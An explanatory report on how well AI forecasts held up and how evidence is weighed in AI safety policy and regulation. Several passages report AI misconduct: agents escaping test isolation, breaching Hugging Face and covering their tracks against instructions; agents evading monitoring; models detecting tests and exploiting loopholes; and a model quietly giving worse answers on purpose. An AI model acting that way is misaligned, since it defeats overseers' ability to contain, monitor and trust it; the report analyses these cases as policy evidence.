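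Epoch tested a newer generation the following month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that no model reached the standard for employees on any task. But Fable 5.2 met about 82 per cent of the requirements on average, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65 per cent. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the figure most people would look up did not show the 17-point gap in practical work. Two Claude models reached the standard Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

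The models ranked their own work above better work by people. This is a problem well beyond this study, because about one in six benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a language model to mark at least some answers.

Another test of professional work produced a different winner. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. Epoch chose tasks that its own staff do. Neither test is a fair sample of all office work, so the most useful one for a buyer is the one that most resembles her own business.

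These studies also help explain why economic effects lag behind test scores. Until a model's work is good enough to use unchecked, a company still needs someone who could have done the job. Hong and colleagues argue that AI will take over a task fairly suddenly once its work no longer needs checking. This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. But a whole job involves more than one easily automated task, and the "normal technology" argument implies further delays while companies reorganise.

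### Scoring the forecasts

To say whether expectations have run ahead of AI, we need to compare forecasts made beforehand with what happened. The usual tool is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and saying "50 per cent" always scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best average score by stating what she really believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

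In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the specialists said 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters got (0.023 − 1)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.95 and the specialists got (0.086 − 1)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving it a 50 per cent chance.

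One poor forecast is weak evidence, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but both groups were also too cautious on the tournament's three other questions about AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and specialists about 25 per cent. The specialists had no such advantage in the tournament as a whole, since most of its questions had nothing to do with AI.

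Few public figures attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for most of them. A chief executive who says that something "could" happen next year may mean a 20 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance. The table therefore gives only the direction of the error for some well-known forecasts that people can now check.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Error |
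|---|---|---|---|
| **Test scores** | | | |
| Professional forecasters, 2021 | The best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | It scored 50% | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, around 2050 | AI did so by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Yann LeCun of Meta, January 2022 | No model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 | Too slow |
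| **Practical and economic effects** | | | |
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | A robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker by about 2022 | None did | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | It came close at Anthropic but not in the industry as a whole | Too fast |
| Respondents to a survey about 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning about $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | They were earning about $30 billion | Too slow |
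| **General AI** | | | |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI would probably surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | It did not | Too fast |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | There would be no AGI in 2025 | There was none | Correct |

The list is a selection, so the number of rows in each direction is not meaningful, but the pattern by subject fits the more systematic evidence. Even people who followed AI closely have usually underestimated how well it would score on tests. Forecasts for 2021 and 2022 were especially poor, partly because forecasters extended past trends just before companies began building much larger models. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer.

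Forecasts of AI's practical effects have been wrong in both directions. Robots and everyday programming took longer than the optimists expected, while sales grew faster and have continued to grow. In October 2026 Stewart put Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be useful and keep paying for it, but not how much more they produce. In his best-known economic warning, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Unemployment has not come near that, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

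The sceptics have a mixed record too. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies, was right about 2025, but his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared months before ChatGPT and a run of much stronger models. He has also bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI won't be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he will pay $2,000 to a charity. If he wins, Brundage will pay $20,000. At those stakes, the bet favours Marcus unless AI has more than about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding.

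In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) made the stronger sceptical claim that language models recombine word patterns from the texts they have learned from, so truth is not a relevant criterion for their answers and "cannot easily become so". The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. Engineers can make correctness a criterion by training a model with rewards only for correct answers or for proofs that a program like Lean accepts. Rehak may still be right that the models do not understand mathematics as people do. His view that companies, not their software, should be responsible for what chatbots tell people does not depend on how capable the chatbots are.

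### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of AGI are the hardest to score, because people disagree about whether it has already arrived. Brockman said at the Astra launch that it had. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. He meant a "jagged" kind of AGI, which matches experts at many things but falls well behind them at others. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much stricter, and a model that cannot satisfy Epoch on a single task is not close to meeting it. A prediction of AGI by 2026 would therefore be right, nearly right or wrong, depending on the definition.

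OpenAI set a more precise target in October 2025, aiming for an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. At the Astra launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that this was the intern he had wanted. He may be right, but he was judging his own company's work, and OpenAI had not published a test for an intern in advance. According to Stewart, results on a new Epoch benchmark show that AI cannot yet automate AI research, though that is a higher bar than an intern has to meet.

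In a 2022 survey of researchers, the median respondent expected an even chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023, the date was 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that the earlier forecasts were based on very little evidence, but it does not show that the later ones are right.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, had AI taking over programming in early 2027 and AI research soon afterwards. In December 2025 its forecasters pushed back their estimate for fully automated programming by about three years. When they checked the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. On 10 November 2026 they moved their dates sharply earlier. Everyone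 who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the change, even the forecaster with the earliest dates had given only a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group publishes its reasons. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. That estimate deserves some caution, because the programmers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed, and a whole laboratory's speed is harder to judge. Unlike most claims about AGI, though, the forecast can soon be checked. Members of the group put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If it does, the most confident of them will have a Brier score, where lower is better, of about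 0.12 and the least confident about 0.42. If it doesn't, those scores will swap. The forecast makes an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable, since it is about what AI companies could do and not whether governments will stop them. But if the companies slow down a little in 2027 and AI hasn't reached that level by 2028, people will argue over whether the slowdown was substantial enough to count.

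## How do expectations change the evidence asked for on AI safety?

The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027. An official who believes this has about a year to find out whether such systems are safe, so she may want to act on early signs of danger, while one who expects them in 2050 can wait for better evidence. They will ask for different amounts of evidence even though both can honestly say they follow it.

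### Why one test can lead to opposite decisions

Suppose two officials are deciding whether to restrict a new AI model. The numbers here are only illustrative. Restricting the model would cost society 10, for instance in delayed medicines, and would prevent a harm that costs 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the unrestricted model would cause the harm, restriction pays when

1,000 × *p* > 10, which means *p* > 1 per cent.

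A laboratory gets a test result that is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, a worried official who put the chance of danger at 5 per cent before the test should now put it at about 21 per cent. A sceptical official who started at 0.1 per cent should now put it at about 0.5 per cent. Both have read the test correctly and they agree about the costs, but only the worried official will restrict the model.

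They would also ask for different evidence. He started below the threshold and would need a result about ten times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe to cross it, so he wants critics to prove the danger. She was above the threshold before anyone ran a test and would leave the model alone only after a result more than five times as likely if it is safe as if it is dangerous, so she wants the company to prove safety. Their apparent disagreement about the burden of proof may really be about what each of them expected beforehand.

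More evidence can still resolve the disagreement. A second, independent test with the same result would bring his estimate to about 2.4 per cent, and he would restrict the model too. In practice, two tests are seldom fully independent, because the testers may have made the same mistake in both.

Expectations about the benefits also matter. If both officials believe a promise that the model will cure a major disease, they may put the loss from restricting it at 100. The threshold then rises to 10 per cent, and even the worried official won't restrict the model until she sees the test. A warning that the harm would be ten times worse divides the threshold by ten.

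### Who has to prove what?

This disagreement became public in 2024 over SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety testing of large models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. When he vetoed the bill, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

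In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address, because they feared a law might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats a library book's account of a poison, for example, adds little marginal risk.

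The news site Transformer noticed that many people who called for evidence-based policy were also sceptical that AI could cause a catastrophe. We would expect this from the threshold example. Their standard of evidence may still be right, but they cannot defend it as neutral, because it depends on how likely they already thought a catastrophe was.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023, described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Such evidence can also go out of date quickly. In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published before December 2025 and could not say whether AI would help computer attackers more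 than defenders. Two months after their report came out, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at attacking software to release.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that asking for too much proof can make proof harder to get, because AI companies hold much of the information. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as a duty to report accidents, because these produce the missing evidence.

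The sceptical official can check this with his own numbers. Suppose a reporting rule costs only 0.05 and prevents one in ten harms. Its benefits exceed its cost at any probability above 0.05 per cent, so he should support it even though he puts the danger at 0.1 per cent. The argument holds only if reporting is inexpensive and somebody acts on the reports. Casper and colleagues are a little quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork negligible, since it would burden a small company more than Google.

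They list 15 such measures, including registers of models and outside risk assessments. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one as of February 2025.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because regulators also demand proof from the makers of new drugs, and that delays the drug rather than the regulation. The effect of demanding proof depends on who has to supply it and what happens in the meantime.

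A clean record can also mislead people who ask for evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle *Challenger* made nine safe flights before it broke apart in 1986. Those nine flights were only enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of disaster was below about 28 per cent per flight.

Casper and colleagues complain most sharply about disclosure. Five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had business ties that it did not mention. Readers should have known that, but the omission does not make the argument about hasty laws wrong. The two groups also agree on more than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and colleagues suggested a register of capable models and a system for reporting harms, but Casper and colleagues objected that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in running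 either one. Casper and Bommasani both later helped write the 2026 edition of the international report.

California has since moved towards process rules. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) addressed the evidence dilemma and recommended both gathering more evidence and changing companies' incentives, for example by encouraging insurance. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

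### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story from a sentence or two. OpenAI published a version 8 per cent of the size and withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" and described the decision as an experiment. This wording was milder than "too dangerous to release", the phrase people remember.

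OpenAI offered very little evidence that its language model GPT-2 was dangerous. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks. OpenAI had also let a few journalists, but no academics, try the full model, and one of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Many language researchers thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity, according to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*.

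OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and asked outside researchers to study them. A team at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The medium-sized model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

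OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already available. A weakness of this reasoning about marginal risk is that small increases can add up, so a company that compares each model only with the last could justify releasing almost anything.

The lack of misuse does not prove that holding GPT-2 back was pointless, because few people had the full model for most of those months. But by August, as OpenAI acknowledged, more than five groups had built their own versions, so a determined propagandist had alternatives. Vanya Cohen, who built one of them, said that withholding the model mostly slowed down research on detecting fake text (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2019).

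OpenAI was wrong, or at least very early, about GPT-2, but its broader worry about misuse was sound. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, although nobody has good figures on how common it is.

### Claude Mythos Preview, seven years later

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies and other organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers used them.

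Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes several, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. In a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working *exploits*, ways to take advantage of a flaw. The previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

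But outsiders could not check most of this. Anthropic said developers had not yet repaired over 99 per cent of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy left readers relying on Anthropic's word. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the company gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. She thought the restricted release served Anthropic's "safety first" image while keeping independent experts from testing the claims.

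Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch because its claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on 198 manual reviews. A sample of that size can be enough. If 90 per cent of 198 randomly chosen findings hold up, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. How the reviewers chose the 198 findings matters more than the size of the sample.

Ottenheimer, a critic of the company, broke down later figures from a Project Glasswing update. Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and had itself rated 6,202 of them as serious. People had checked 1,752 and found that 90.6 per cent, or almost 1,600, were real. If the checked ones are typical of the 6,202, about 5,600 of those are real. "Thousands" was therefore probably right, but 23,019 is not a count of real flaws.

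The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, because a model that succeeds half the time would still have about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding three times or fewer. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

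The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. On about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also led to a surge in spending on finding them. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

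Some sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos and had caused no disaster. Epoch found that part of the confusion came from test results for an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Bowman had warned about this kind of underclaiming.

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as proof that the company had "played the media like a fiddle", as he thought OpenAI had in 2019. But Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models once it had developed safeguards, so the release does not show that the warning was insincere. It is fair to ask whether two months were enough to make the safeguards reliable.

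The safeguards caused a different problem for anyone testing the model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model at first gave deliberately worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. An outside researcher measuring its ability to help build advanced AI would have underestimated it. After protests, Anthropic changed the model to either refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user in both cases.

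Critics called both announcements marketing, and both brought their companies a lot of publicity. Nobody could tell from that criticism which model was more dangerous, but the tests show it fairly clearly. According to The Decoder, the programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified.

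### When a safety promise becomes a duty

Many of the safety rules for AI companies began as the companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy in which it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul the following year, 16 companies promised to publish such plans. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of what the plans contain is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions, including California with SB 53, have begun to make parts of it compulsory.

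AI companies' safety promises fit van Lente's promise-requirement cycle well. "We will develop AI safely" is too vague to check, so companies turned it into lists of dangerous abilities, tests for them and the safeguards each ability would require. Legislators could then write a law around these documents, but this means the companies wrote the standard they now have to meet. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its plan but lets it change the plan if it publishes the new version and explains why it made the change.

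In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors carried on. Khlaaf, in comments on the AI Now Institute's website, said the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thought its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Competition is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's policy change. In the two-lab game, a lab that holds back alone loses money to its rival, and it loses more as competition gets fiercer. A promise to pause alone is therefore hardest to keep when it would matter most. Anthropic at least changed its policy in public, as the US Department of Energy did when it cut its hydrogen targets, so legislators learned that they could not count on such a promise.

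People still judge Anthropic by the old promise. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision as one reason.

Both leading companies then paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He added that Anthropic would not release any new frontier models to the public until it had better filters against misuse, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

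It is hard to say how much the six-week delay improves safety. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, probably because smaller experiments continue at Anthropic and its rivals keep working. The time may still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to improve security. In a voluntary pause, unlike a commitment, the company decides when to stop and restart, so outsiders can't check its decision against a condition written in advance.

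### What companies had to show after the escapes

In 2026, several companies' models got out of the environments where researchers were testing them. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated from one another reached the internet, worked together and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Phillips, they did this despite explicit instructions to stay offline, and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Meta and Google also admitted that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

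People who fear a loss of control can read these incidents as models ignoring limits, while people who doubt such fears can read them as badly configured tests. Anthropic's own account partly supports both readings. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the incidents, but so would more careful behavior by the models.

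Before the escapes, companies' safety evidence was mostly about misuse by users. Companies tested whether a model would help someone make a weapon or write malicious code, and whether its safeguards would stop that. Now people also want to know whether a company can keep a model inside a test, notice if it gets out and shut it down quickly. A company needs to show this even for a model it never plans to sell.

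OpenAI's September pause followed one such failure, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. It can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases like those for driverless cars, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This shifts some of the burden of proof onto the team, which must now argue that the next step is safe, although OpenAI still judges that argument itself.

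Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They reported in October that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that some training runs had begun without any monitoring. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. A company would have been unlikely to produce this evidence on its own.

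Governments have also asked for more evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law. The subpoenas were part of a wider consumer protection inquiry, so the escapes were probably only one reason for these demands.

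### Who produces the evidence?

AI companies have their models months before anyone else and know about accidents that nobody outside has heard of. They also have reasons to keep quiet about what they know. According to Casper and colleagues, lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. They also note that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. So if a company hasn't published any problems, that is weak evidence that there were none.

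AI companies have left out information that would help others judge their models. Anthropic published no false-positive rate with its first claims about Mythos, and OpenAI showed GPT-2 to journalists before academics. They may have done so to make their models look more impressive, but that is only a suspicion. Motives on the other side of the argument are also unproven. Historians have documented that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. It is plausible that some people now use "evidence-based AI policy" for the same purpose, but a resemblance to tobacco lobbying does not show that they do.

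Regulators mostly learn about AI from others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence people send to US agencies in public comments on possible rules. It warns of *information capture*, in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of a regulator's decision.

University research does not fully solve this problem. A 2020 study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which Casper and colleagues cite, found that most of the computer science professors it examined had worked for or received money from large technology companies. To show that these ties distort findings, someone would have to compare the results of researchers with and without them on the same question.

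Government testers have less reason to favour a company, but a product can still mislead them. Until a scandal in 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars used software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so the models themselves distort the results.

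If an AI system can recognise a test, passing it can be much less informative. In the earlier example, an unsafe system passed an outside laboratory's test only 10 times in 100, so a pass raised a listener's confidence from 30 to about 80 per cent. If an unsafe system instead recognises the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 55 times in 100, and a pass should raise the listener's confidence only to about 43 per cent.

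## Can claims about the future be made to answer to evidence?

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but people can decide at that point what would count against it and who will judge. Medicine, pollution control and securities law have faced this problem for decades, so some of the remedies proposed for AI already have a track record in those fields.

### Writing the test down first

Suppose a drug company measures 20 different effects of a new pill, from heart attacks to sleep. If the pill does nothing and the measurements are independent, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level is

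1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

A company that chooses its main result after a trial can usually report a success. Trial registration makes researchers state publicly, before they start, what they will measure. This prevents the worrying kind of repair work, in which enactors quietly change what counts as success.

The United States opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large, government-funded trials of heart drugs and food supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Registration probably explains part of this drop, but newer treatments also had to improve on existing care that was already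 better.

Researchers can still break the rules if nobody checks. Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the trials' original plans and found that only 9 had reported everything properly. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and they published 23 of the letters.

An AI company could register in advance the version of its model, the tests, the number of attempts and the passing score. AI companies have hardly tried this, so there are no comparable figures on whether it works. Cheating would be easier than in medicine, because a drug trial needs patients and hospitals, while a company can test a model privately overnight and then register only the tests it expects to pass.

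In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions were scored with independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. A useful register would therefore have to list every attempt. It would also have to list every forecast, because someone who makes 50 predictions can advertise only the 5 that came true.

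### Who should pay the tester?

Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not publish, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. They also reduce the company's control over the evidence and can pass on caveats that customers would otherwise never hear.

The best experiment on what keeps outside testers honest took place in factories in Gujarat, India. Each factory had to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a customer. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. Auditors were assigned to those factories at random and were paid from a common fund, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those at the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard,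 and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show which one mattered most. But it gives good reason to worry about AI evaluators who depend on the company for money or for access to its next model. A company can also give testers too little time, or reserve the right to veto what they publish.

Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI evaluation. A regulator could run one by randomly assigning evaluators to some models, letting companies choose the evaluators for others, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

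### Paying for results

In 2004 DARPA kept its $1 million prize because no driverless vehicle crossed the desert. The teams won nothing for bold promises. A funder who pays for specified results removes much of the reward for exaggeration that traps both directors in the two-lab game.

Vaccines provide some evidence that this can work on a large scale. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion towards vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers would receive the money only for vaccines that an independent committee judged to meet a published standard. Michael Kremer and two colleagues later found that use of these vaccines in poor countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

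One comparison between two vaccines is modest evidence. It is especially weak evidence about distant goals like AGI, because the pneumococcal vaccines were close to completion when the funders made their offer.

An AI company could make a safety commitment in the same form, promising to stop training if a named outsider found that its model had reached a stated level of danger. Companies still mostly judge their own safety commitments, so this version of the remedy is untested. A company could make such a commitment meaningless by choosing a friendly judge or a convenient measure, such as the profit test OpenAI and Microsoft chose for AGI.

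### When an exaggeration becomes a legal case

Legal penalties can discourage exaggeration. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what they tell customers. Both have brought cases over *AI washing*, which means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's AI.

The table draws on *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, and on an account by another firm, Benesch.

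| Company | Claim | What the regulator found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI could predict which companies would "make it big" | It did not have the AI it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false and misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, an advertising firm | Its AI had analysed hundreds of millions of rows of data to detect fraud | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
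| Workado, a software seller | Its tool was 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text | It was 53% accurate | Ordered to stop making the claim, with no fine |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases without human help | Contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders | Founder pleaded not guilty and had not yet stood trial in June 2026 |

These cases are about what a product could already do, which makes them much easier to prove than a case about a forecast. The SEC's then enforcement director was mainly warning firms not to say they use AI before they have built it, although JD Supra's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable* presents the warning as covering forward-looking claims too. A 1995 law also protects public companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, so an executive can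 reduce the legal risk by saying "we expect" instead of "we have". The protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Nobody has measured how many false AI claims these cases have deterred. The SEC (2026) brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September, and Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency's current approach as "quality over quantity". A small company that exaggerates is therefore unlikely to face enforcement.

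Penalties for unsupported AI claims are not always severe. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, Workado must now have "competent and reliable evidence" for its claims and send the FTC annual reports for four years. The standard is sensible, but a seller who pays no fine has little to lose by exaggerating until the FTC notices.

Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that the agency now thought the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. This was only a limited retreat from policing claims about AI, because the complaint was that customers could use Rytr's tool to deceive people, not that Rytr had lied about how well it worked. The FTC resolved two more cases over AI marketing in early 2026, according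 to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026).

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the FTC turned to much larger companies, sending Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It also asked for marketing materials, which would let its lawyers compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records. On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

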